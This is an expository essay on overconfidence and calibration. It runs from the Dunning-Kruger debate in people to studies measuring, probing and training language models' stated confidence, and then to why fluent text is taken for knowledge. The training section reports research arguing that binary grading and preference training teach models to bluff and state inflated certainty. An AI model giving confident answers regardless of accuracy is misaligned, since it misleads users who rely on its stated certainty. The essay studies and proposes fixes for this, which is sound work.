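The best-known claim about ability and self-knowledge is that the least competent people are the most overconfident. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported this in 1999, after testing students on humor, grammar and logic. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same knowledge to notice a mistake as to avoid it, so a student who doesn't know a rule of grammar can't tell when she has broken it.

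PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023) gives scores from the original research that make the effect look less dramatic. On a 20-question test, the bottom quarter got about 10 right and the top quarter about 17, and both groups guessed they had gotten about 14. The bottom quarter overestimated their scores by about 4 and the top quarter underestimated theirs by about 3, so the two groups were almost equally far off.

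The article also describes a simulation of 1,154 imaginary people with random test scores and random self-ratings. When they are divided into quarters by test score, the average self-rating in each quarter is around the 50th percentile. The bottom quarter's average test score is at the 12.5th percentile, so its members overrate themselves by an average of 37.5 points, while the top quarter underrate themselves by as much. If everybody rates themselves 12 points higher because they think they are better than average, the bottom quarter overrate themselves by about 50 points, as Kruger and Dunning found.

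This shows that the famous graph is weak evidence for the double burden, but it doesn't show that incompetent people know they are incompetent. The simulated people, from top to bottom, know nothing about their own ability, so those at the bottom don't realize they are incompetent. To support the double burden, researchers would have to find that real people at the bottom know less about their own ability than those at the top.

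Luck makes the graph even harder to interpret. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* describes a reanalysis of data from thousands of people by Dawson and de Meza, who explain overconfidence as a signal of ability. After allowing for randomness in both scores and self-estimates, they found that the most able people tended to be the most overconfident.

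Such a correction can change the result, as Pallier and colleagues' figures show. On their open-ended test of general knowledge, recruits who scored 10 points higher were only about 7 points more confident, so they looked less overconfident. But the test was short, and only about 68 percent of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between people. An extra 10 points therefore implies only about 6.8 points of extra knowledge. Confidence rose by about as much as knowledge did, and the link between ability and overconfidence disappears. On the multiple-choice version, the same 6.8 points of extra knowledge went with only 4 points of extra confidence, so the more able recruits still appear less overconfident.

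This correction is rough because it assumes that luck affects scores but not confidence. A recruit who happens to get questions she knows will rightly be more confident in her answers. Such corrections can go too far, which is one reason to be careful about the claim that the effect is reversed.

In The Psychologist, the researchers who proposed the effect replied to earlier statistical criticism. They argued that critics had confused the effect with one way of measuring it, and that other methods avoid the problem. For example, in a class of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients, 36 failed. Researchers can ask whether the students who failed knew they had failed, without dividing the class into quarters by performance.

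Some newer studies suggest that weaker students have less self-knowledge. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien, 2026), 383 undergraduates judged each of their answers on an English test. Low performers were highly confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones. In another study, 653 college students estimated an exam score and then said how sure they were of the estimate. Among high performers, students whose estimates were further off were less sure of them, while among low performers such students were more sure.

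These are better tests of the double burden than the original graph, because they measure whether people can tell their good judgments from their bad ones. Their results are also the opposite of those in Hu and colleagues' memory experiments. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone who forgets a word can usually tell during the test that nothing comes to mind, but someone with a mistaken idea about grammar has an answer and no reason to doubt it.

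Studies of political knowledge conflict in a similar way. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, reports that people who know little about politics generally admit it. Dolan (2026) describes a study that reached the conclusion in the article's title, *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident*. Both findings could be true, because a person who says she doesn't know much about politics, expects to get 4 questions out of 10 right and gets 2 has admitted her ignorance and is still overconfident.

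### Whether overconfidence is a stable trait

If some people are overconfident about everything, calibration might be a general characteristic like intelligence. In 2023, researchers tested this by asking 381 American baseball fans to predict the winners of games, solve visual puzzles and guess strangers' weights from photographs, with ten questions in each task. After each task, the fans estimated their own score, the average score and how widely scores varied. Ten months later, 138 of them repeated the tasks and did a new one.

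| Average correlation between tasks | Overestimation | Overplacement | Overprecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Ten months later | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Fans who overestimated their score on one task were only slightly more likely to do so on another. Overprecision looks much more like a trait, partly because of how the researchers calculated it. They compared the spread of scores each fan expected with the real spread, which was the same for everybody. To calculate overestimation, they subtracted each fan's actual score from the score the fan expected. The actual scores were partly luck, and on the baseball predictions the fans did no better than chance.

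The high correlation may also reflect a habit of filling in the same kind of form the same way. To check whether different measures of certainty agree, the researchers showed 242 other people ten blurred pictures and asked what each one showed. They then had these people estimate their scores and express their certainty about the estimate in four ways: a rating from 1 to 7, a bet of up to a dollar, a 90 percent range, and a probability for each possible score. All four measures concern the same belief, but the average correlation between them was only 0.11, compared with 0.46 in simulated people with coherent beliefs and similar amounts of random error. Among basketball fans predicting the result of a game, the average correlation was 0.20.

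Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024) used the blurred pictures in *Individual differences in overconfidence* because they wanted to measure general overconfidence separately from skill. People see each picture for a quarter of a second and choose between two answers, such as a chimpanzee and a baseball player. Since almost everyone is guessing, differences in how many they think they got right should mostly reflect differences in confidence. But the baseball fans got 5.6 out of 10 right on average and thought they had gotten 2.4. Guessing should give about 5, so many of the fans may have counted only the pictures they felt they had recognized.

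Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, accept that correlations between single measures tend to be modest. But when they analyzed many measures together, they found a "core overconfidence" that was stable over time and common to overestimation, overplacement and overprecision.

Weak correlations between single tasks are compatible with a stable trait, because adding tasks together averages out the luck in each one. If the average correlation between tasks is *r*, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between the total from *k* tasks and the total from another *k* tasks of the same kind:

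*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Among the baseball fans, overestimation on one task correlated at 0.12 with overestimation on another, which implies a reliability of 0.29 for a score that combines three tasks and 0.73 for one that combines 20. The same people will therefore show almost no trait when a psychologist looks at one task at a time, but a fairly stable one when 20 tasks are combined.

Combining tasks can also produce a false trait, because stable differences in ability can look like stable differences in overconfidence. Someone who does badly on every test will look overconfident on every test unless her confidence is correspondingly low. To avoid this, Lawson and colleagues chose tasks on which people's accuracy was as unrelated as possible, and they still found the core. It correlated with narcissism and with actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against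 one's own opinions. These relationships generally came from either confidence or accuracy, rather than both.

Among the baseball fans, for example, the more open-minded people overestimated their scores on the visual puzzles less (the correlation was −0.15). This was because they solved more puzzles, while their estimates of their own scores did not differ significantly from other people's. Open-mindedness may have helped them solve the puzzles without helping them judge their own performance.

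Genes seem to play a modest part in overconfidence. Tymula (2025), in *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, reports that among 1,120 twins, genes accounted for about 19 percent of the differences in overestimation and 17 percent of those in overplacement. Most of the rest came from influences that twins don't share. In such studies, that category also includes measurement error, which is large for overconfidence, so the lasting part of the trait could be more heritable than these figures suggest.

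Intelligence is considered a general trait because people who score well on one test tend to score well on others. Overconfidence is less consistent across tests. Among Pallier and colleagues' recruits, scores on vocabulary and abstract reasoning, which seem to have little in common, had correlations of 0.24 to 0.33. Among the baseball fans, the correlation for overestimation was about half that. An employer who knows that an applicant overestimated her score on one short test can therefore infer very little about whether she will overestimate her score on the next.

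## How well language models know when they are right

The calibration tests that psychologists give to people also work on language models. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. They also train "reasoning models" to write out long intermediate steps before answering.

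### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". A researcher could try to measure the model's confidence by looking up the probability it assigned to "Sydney" when it produced that word. But many companies do not reveal these probabilities, and the probability of a word can differ from the probability that a claim is true. Michael and colleagues ran into the second problem. A model that has already written "therefore the answer should be C" in its reasoning will assign a very high probability to the letter C in its final answer, however poor the reasoning was.

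The researcher could also ask the question several times and count how often the answer is "Sydney". Or she could ask the model for a percentage, either with the answer or in a separate request that includes the answer. She could also look for hedging words such as "probably", but these are hard to score. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies containing phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had not planned how to turn them into numbers.

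*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated confidence, given as a percentage, with the agreement among their repeated answers to the same question. The study used 99 trivia questions and two recent models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

| Source of confidence | DeepSeek: ROC area | DeepSeek: calibration error | Claude: ROC area | Claude: calibration error |
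|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage given with the answer | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Percentage given afterward | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.14 |

The ROC area is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The stated percentages separated right answers from wrong ones very well. Agreement between repeated answers did much worse because the models often repeated their mistakes. For four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight, all three additional answers matched the original. A model that has learned to associate Australia's capital with Sydney will probably answer "Sydney" every time.

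With so few wrong answers, the figures are uncertain. They also depend on how the researcher asks. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request, or asked for the chance that the answer was wrong, the percentages for the same answers changed by 4 to 8 points on average. For between 4 and 9 percent of the answers, the percentage crossed 80, so a program that accepted only answers above that threshold would have accepted or rejected them depending on the phrasing.

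Marking errors can also make a model look overconfident when it is rightly sure of its answer. Automatic marking counted four of DeepSeek's right answers and three of Claude's as wrong. In one case, the answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight.

### Models from 2024 and 2025

Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025, which were 88 percent confident on average and right 79 percent of the time. Five were reasoning models, such as GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six were chat models, such as GPT-4o. The models answered six sets of questions and, like people, showed a hard-easy effect. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where they got 59 percent right. On easier questions about science and reading passages, every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident.

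The lifespan questions give the clearest evidence because official life tables supply the real probability that each guess is close enough. When a guess had to be within one year of the truth, the models' average confidence was 34 percent, but the real probability was about 10 percent. When it only had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 81 percent and the real probability was 92 percent. Random variation in scores explains part of the hard-easy effect in people, but it cannot explain this result.

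| Lifespan questions | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average real probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with real probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The reasoning models and the chat models guessed lifespans about equally well. Even the best possible guesses would have had only a 57 percent chance of being right on average. But the reasoning models were much better at telling which of their guesses were likely to be right. Claude Haiku 3, the most overconfident of the chat models, was about 80 percent confident on average, and its confidence hardly changed as the questions got harder. Most of the reasoning models are also newer than most of the chat models, so the difference may not come from reasoning alone.

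More reasoning does not always improve a model's calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 and found that they often stated more than 85 percent confidence in wrong answers. In the two models whose amount of reasoning could be varied, more reasoning raised accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 10.8 percent and lowered the calibration error by 5.5 percent. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it raised accuracy only slightly and made calibration worse.

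A likely explanation is that reasoning helps with questions a model can work out. It can help the model solve a science problem or realize that a one-year range for a lifespan is very narrow. But if the model never learned a date, reasoning cannot supply it and may only produce more arguments for a wrong guess.

### Newer models

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results for 15 newer models on 200 private questions, which the models could not have seen in training. Some questions required arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The rest were meant to be unanswerable, such as what color a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day.

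Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, with 83 percent of its answers right. The researchers ranked Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated, though both models had a Brier score of 0.103. Claude got fewer answers right, so its confidence must have been more informative to match Gemini's score. Five of the 15 models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and always states 25 percent confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

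Both leading models beat the human tester, who scored 0.105, but this is weak evidence that models are better calibrated than people. The margin was only 0.002, and the tester was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

The best models stated about 25 percent confidence on the unanswerable questions, which is right for a blind guess among four options, but they answered correctly much more often than that. The wrong options may have been easier to rule out than the question writer intended. If so, the models had some useful information and were underconfident.

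Forecasting contests use questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so models can't have memorized them. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute's later results, which *The copier line* examines, are more consistent with the best AI systems having caught up. Metaculus, which runs forecasting contests, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on 99 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. The gap was small, whereas a year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points per question.

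These scores show that the best systems forecast well, but they do not measure calibration alone. Some forecasters on the institute's leaderboard see a market price, which is a probability they could copy. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price they saw, and none clearly beat it. A system could therefore earn a very good score by repeating other people's well-calibrated probabilities.

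### Internal and stated confidence

A model whose stated confidence is unreliable may still have better information about its accuracy internally, but the raw probability of its answer is often a worse guide than the confidence it states. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, Michael and colleagues found that answer probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and slightly less well calibrated. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a much bigger difference in calibration when three small models solved math problems, with errors of 68 to 75 points for answer probabilities and 15 to 36 points for stated confidence.

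Answer probabilities become more useful once researchers correct them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-4o by dividing its raw scores for the possible answers by 4.1 before converting them to probabilities. If the model originally gave one of four options 99 percent and split the rest equally, the correction lowers that option to 57 percent. After the correction, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.046. In all four models the researchers analyzed, the corrected probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

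Miao and Ungar fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the numbers a model computes internally on the way to its next token, to predict how often the model would solve a given problem in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the real success rate, even though nobody had asked the model about its confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state as a percentage.

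The two probes' weights were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The model's activity therefore contained good information about its chance of success, but the model apparently made little use of that information when it stated a percentage.

The mismatch was worse when a model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply. The internal patterns for high confidence and high accuracy then pointed in opposite directions (−0.63), but were weakly aligned (0.26) when the model only rated its confidence. This suggests asking for confidence in a separate request. However, Meyer and colleagues found that separate requests worsened calibration in both of their newer models, so the advice may not apply to every model or kind of question.

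In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced how two models with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) come to state such high percentages. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced its answer with the right one, and asked how confident it was. In the cases they chose to study, the model was less confident in the right answer than it had been in its own wrong one.

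Zhao and colleagues compared the model's activity before and after the swap and found the parts that pushed the percentage up. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6 percent of the total, reduced the model's preference for high numbers over low ones by 74 to 79 percent. Mostly the same parts were responsible on three different sets of questions, which suggests a general tendency to state high numbers.

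Miao and Ungar conclude that models are overconfident because they fail to report information they already have. This explanation may hold only for some models and questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found strong support for it when testing Gemma 3 4B on trivia. The model's stated confidence had an area under the ROC curve of 0.55, barely better than chance, while a probe of its activity reached 0.81. But when Kumaran and colleagues probed the larger Gemma 3 27B just before it answered difficult multiple-choice questions, they got only 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.62 from its answer probabilities. In that test, they found no better hidden information for the model to report.

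### Whether stated confidence is only more text

One could accept all these measurements and still doubt that a stated percentage expresses confidence at all. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that when someone asks a model how confident it is, the answer is simply more text. In their view, models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they do. They add that a program trained to continue text has no natural way to abstain. (All three are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio, and their paper promotes a rival kind of model trained on numerical records.)

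Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence is connected to what it does. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded its confidence in each answer. Then they repeated the questions with an option to abstain and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 57 percent of the questions, mostly those it had been less confident about. Its corrected answer probabilities predicted abstention much better than the difficulty or wording of the questions did.

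The researchers measured stated confidence by showing each model its earlier answer in a separate request and asking it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models, these labels helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for answer probabilities and difficulty. Labels that only imitated the way people talk would be unlikely to predict what the same model does in a different conversation. Skeptics can point to a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers left out of the analysis and which abstained on only 4 percent of questions.

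Kumaran and colleagues also tried to show that a model's confidence affects whether it abstains. Gemma 3 27B normally abstained on 28 percent of questions. They then added a pattern associated with high confidence to the model's activity. At full strength, this reduced abstention to 7 percent, and reversing the pattern raised it to 67 percent.

This experiment is less conclusive than it appears from those numbers. The researchers found the pattern by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred answering over abstaining with questions where that preference was weaker, so adding the pattern should reduce abstention even if it had nothing to do with confidence. They also manipulated internal confidence, so the experiment doesn't show that stated confidence has any effect of its own.

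Vandeventer and colleagues are right that nothing forces a model's stated percentage to match its accuracy, and the effect of rewording the request supports their skepticism. Nothing forces a doctor's "80 percent" to be accurate either, but patients can check how often such diagnoses are right. Researchers can also measure whether a model's percentages are informative, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave a right answer a higher percentage than a wrong one about 94 percent of the time.

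### How training leads to overconfidence

The first stage of training probably encourages calibration, because developers grade a model's predictions of the next token by the logarithmic score, and the model does best when its probabilities match how often each token comes next. Mei and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4, before preference training, had a calibration error of only 0.7 percentage points on part of a broad knowledge test. All the reasoning models that Mei and colleagues tested had much larger errors.

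Later training is less favorable to calibration. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that developers teach models to bluff through the way they grade answers. Most leading tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under those rules, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right scores more on average than "I don't know", so developers who want a high score have a reason to train their models to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in advance, like the exam on which Nora outscored Victor.

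Giving a model a rule doesn't ensure that it will follow the rule correctly. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a set level, and it became far too cautious. Even when the level was only 46 percent, it would abstain about half the time when it had 80 percent confidence in an answer.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on math problems, rewarding only right answers. The model's accuracy in math rose from 59 to 64 percent, but its calibration error there fell only from 34 to 32 points, and on other subjects the error rose from 47 to 52. This fits the argument about grading, but the model was already very overconfident before this training, so the reward did not cause most of the problem.

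Preference training is another likely cause. Developers ask people to compare answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. If people prefer answers that sound sure, the model will learn to sound sure whether or not it is right. Miao and Ungar found that later training can greatly increase stated confidence, but doesn't always. In their tests, the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B never averaged more than 52 percent, while the instruction-trained version averaged 88 percent. The basic version of Mistral 7B averaged between 34 and 65 percent in different tests, and the instruction-trained version averaged 63 percent. Instruction training involves more than preference training, so these comparisons can't show how much of the increase comes from people's preferences.

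### Scoring rules as rewards

If ordinary grading encourages bluffing, a proper scoring rule should discourage it. A training method called RLCR uses the Brier score for this purpose:

reward = *y* − (*p* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *p* is the stated confidence. A model with a chance *q* of being right gets the highest average reward, *q*², by stating *q*. It can therefore increase its average reward both by stating its chances accurately and by improving them.

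Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on math problems, with and without a preparatory stage of their own.

| Training | Calibration error, math | Calibration error, other subjects | ROC area, math | ROC area, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 46.9 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 31.5 | 51.5 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 14.5 | 31.2 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Preparation, then RLCR | 8.6 | 18.2 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

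In math, RLCR more than halved the calibration error without reducing accuracy. It helped less on other subjects, where the model's stated confidence was still off by 31 points on average.

The remaining error is partly because models rarely state low confidence before training. In the three models that Wang and colleagues examined at that stage, fewer than 5 percent of answers came with a confidence below 50 percent. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses such rewards, has a model answer many times and strengthens the responses that earn above-average rewards. If the model almost never gives a low confidence figure, the training has few chances to reward one.

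Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being right, but states 95 percent confidence in 98 of every 100 attempts and 30 percent in the other two. Stating 30 percent instead of 95 would lower its Brier penalty from 0.63 to 0.21. But according to Wang and colleagues' formula, the push toward 30 percent is only about a thirteenth as strong as it would be if the model stated the two figures equally often.

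The preparatory stage gets the model used to a wider range of confidence levels. The researchers collect 50 answers to each question and give each answer a new confidence, which is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 were right, the right answers get 80 percent and the wrong ones 30 percent, so the average across all 50 is still 60 percent. The model then trains on equal numbers of answers at each level of confidence.

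Wang and colleagues tried this preparation with RLCR and four other reward methods. On subjects other than math, it reduced calibration error from 24–48 points to 17–19. This is a large improvement, but an error of 17 points is still too high for users to rely on a model's stated confidence.

The logarithmic score can also serve as a training reward. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues report that it reduced calibration error from 26.5 to 9.8 points in Llama-3-8B and from 27.3 to 15.3 in Mistral-7B, while accuracy fell by a point or less. Their method, CogAlign, reduced the error to 7.5 and 7.8 points, respectively. It sets a target confidence from ten sampled answers, based mainly on the share that are right, with an adjustment for how varied the wrong ones are. It then rewards the model for stating that confidence.

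The adjustment sets the target at 25 percent if all ten answers are wrong and identical, even though an answer that is always wrong should get a confidence near zero. Li and colleagues want the figure to reflect how firmly a model holds a belief, even a false one. This aim differs from calibration and can conflict with it, although calibration did improve in their tests.

Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B shows how easily such training can fail. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence in 98 percent of its answers. Cacioli had it answer each training question ten times and set the question's target confidence from the number of right answers. At first Cacioli kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it mistakes. This left nearly all the targets at 95 percent, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn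 from. Its ROC area fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

When Cacioli put the other questions back, the area rose to 0.77. A version trained on the same targets in random order stayed at 0.50, so the model had learned something about which answers were likely to be right. However, the model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95 or 5 percent, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57 to 50 percent. Cacioli had planned only the first version in advance, so the successful one needs replication.

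### Corrections after training

Developers can also correct the percentages a model gives without changing the model itself. Answers that Cacioli's model marked 95 percent were right 77 percent of the time, and those it marked 5 percent were right 22 percent of the time. Replacing the two labels with 77 and 22 would make the model calibrated on similar questions but would not improve its discrimination. The new labels could also be wrong on harder questions.

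Miao and Ungar used their probe to correct a model's stated confidence separately for each question. The probe estimated the chance that the model would solve the problem, and they then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it would state roughly that figure. On math problems, this reduced calibration error from 15 to 4 points in Llama, from 35 to 3 in Mistral and from 36 to 11 in Qwen. The method requires access to the model's internal activity and a set of questions with known answers. Miao and Ungar also averaged 50 statements of confidence for each question, which would be slow and expensive in ordinary use.

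Zhao and colleagues directly altered the parts of Qwen and Llama that inflate confidence. On a test of factual questions, this reduced Qwen's calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 and Llama's from 0.57 to 0.02. But the setting that gave Llama its lowest calibration error had a Brier score of 0.161, while a milder setting had a calibration error of 0.06 and a better Brier score of 0.146. The stronger correction probably made Llama's percentages less informative about which answers were right. Calibration error alone would not show that loss, just as it did not show that the forecaster who announced a 30 percent chance of rain every morning was uninformative.

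Mei and colleagues tried a correction that needs no access to a model's internal activity. They gave a model's reasoning to a new session and asked it to look for flaws before stating a confidence. In one example, a model had answered with 75 percent confidence that Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra in 1961. The correct year was 1969. The new session flagged the answer as resting on guesses about the artists' lives and lowered the confidence to 20 percent.

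This resembles asking people to write down a reason against their answer, and the results were similarly mixed. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On one of the easier question sets, the most critical version of the instructions slightly increased the average calibration error, perhaps because it lowered confidence in good answers as well as bad ones.

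## Why fluent and certain text is taken for intelligence

Most chatbot users read clear paragraphs in an assured tone and have to decide whether to believe them without ever seeing the chatbot's calibration curve. They have made similar decisions about other people all their lives, and one cue they have learned to use is how easily and firmly a person speaks.

### The inference from fluency to knowledge

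Suppose Paula, a trainee pharmacist, answers 100 questions about medicines and gets half right. She learned the vocabulary and the facts together, so she usually speaks easily about drugs she knows and hesitates over the others. A chatbot also gets half right, but it writes every answer in the same polished style.

| | Fluent answers | Right | Hesitant answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paula | 55 | 40 (73%) | 45 | 10 (22%) |
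| Chatbot | 100 | 50 (50%) | 0 | – |

A listener is right to trust Paula's fluent answers more than her hesitant ones. But if he gives the chatbot's fluent answers the same 73 percent confidence that Paula's deserve, he will be overconfident by 23 points.

In inferring this, he assumes that people speak more fluently and firmly about what they know, and that the chatbot does too.

Confidence is a rough guide to accuracy in people, since a person is usually right more often when she is surer. It is less useful for comparing people, because the more confident of two people is only slightly more likely to be the more accurate. Courts face the same problem with eyewitnesses, who can be very sure and wrong even under good conditions. *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory* (2013) calls confidence "a useful but imperfect indicator of truth" and advises against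 convicting anyone on eyewitness testimony alone.

Fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge in a chatbot than in a pharmacist. A pharmacist's fluency is informative partly because it takes years to learn to talk like one, and a trainee who bluffs in front of colleagues risks being found out. A language model can learn the style of a dosing guide from its training text without learning the right dose, and later training may make it sound even more certain. An assured paragraph is no harder for it to produce than a hesitant one. A reader learns almost nothing from a model's expression of certainty if it expresses certainty nearly every time, as Gemma 3 4B did before Cacioli trained it.

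*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on trust in chatbots. The researchers wrote a right and a wrong answer to a question about labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The right answer gives a typical starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gives 500 mg. The wording is otherwise identical, including the advice to consult a healthcare professional, so nobody could tell from the style which answer was safe to follow.

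Fluent writing is better evidence of how much a system has absorbed than of whether a particular sentence is true. Readers are right to infer that a program that writes coherently about pharmacology, contract law and medieval farming has absorbed far more than one that produces garbled sentences. But they shouldn't trust a particular dose or date on that basis, because the same system writes its errors just as fluently. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus reviews the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new kind of challenge.

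### Why easy statements seem true

Ease of reading can affect whether people believe a statement, even when no speaker is involved. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. The colors had no bearing on whether the statements were true, but people judged the easy-to-read ones true more often than chance would predict. They did not do so with the hard-to-read ones.

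Repetition has a similar effect. In a 1977 experiment by Lynn Hasher and colleagues, students attended three sessions two weeks apart and in each rated how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of the statements that students saw only once stayed about the same. Psychologists call this the truth effect. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, counts it among the weaknesses in users that make language models seem designed to deceive.

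The usual explanation is that people find familiar statements easier to take in, and familiar statements are true more often than random ones. Like Paula's fluency, ease is then a reasonable cue that can mislead when something else produces it, such as dark ink or a well-built sentence. Repetition can also mislead chatbot users who doubt an answer and ask the question again. Meyer and colleagues found that models often repeat their mistakes, and when that happens, the user has a more familiar answer but hardly any more evidence for it.

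These experiments measured small shifts in judgments about trivia, mostly on topics where people had little other information. They make it plausible that readers believe a claim somewhat more just because it is smoothly written, but they don't show how large the effect is when a reader knows the subject or has something to lose.

### Confident advisers and witnesses

People also prefer advisers who sound sure. Price et al. (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments.

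This preference can favor the worse forecaster. Suppose two advisers pick the same stocks and 70 percent of their picks rise. One gives each pick a 70 percent chance of rising, and the other gives it 90 percent. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.21 and 0.25. The second adviser sounds more expert but scores no better than someone who gives every stock a 50 percent chance.

The students seem to have read confidence as a sign of knowledge, which Price et al. call the confidence heuristic. Confidence made them think that an adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had been on the right side more often. Students who enjoyed thinking hard did not seem less prone to the heuristic and, if anything, liked the overconfident adviser more.

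Listeners hold confidence against a speaker when they catch a mistake. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to some uncertainty. In half the versions, the witness also made an error, saying that a thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

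Students believed a confident witness more than an unsure one when neither made a mistake, but less when both did. A guilty verdict was as likely when the prosecution witness was unsure and made a mistake as when the witness was confident and made none.

With only about 12 students per version, the first experiment would be weak evidence by itself, but a second experiment with 103 people had the same result. Participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one, and at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues interpret this as a judgment about calibration. A witness who was sure of something false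 has shown that her certainty means little, so she loses much more credibility than a witness who was wrong but unsure.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney combine the two sets of findings. People assume that a speaker's confidence is a valid cue when they know nothing else about the speaker, but stop relying on it once they learn how well it matches the facts. On their account, credibility ultimately depends on whether speakers were justified in believing what they said, so a jury that reasoned this way would forgive the nurse with the faulty thermometer.

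Judging calibration is harder than judging confidence because a listener has to remember both how sure a speaker was and whether she was right. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged 5 and 6 used speakers' confidence and accuracy to decide whom to believe, but only adults trusted speakers less for being poorly calibrated.

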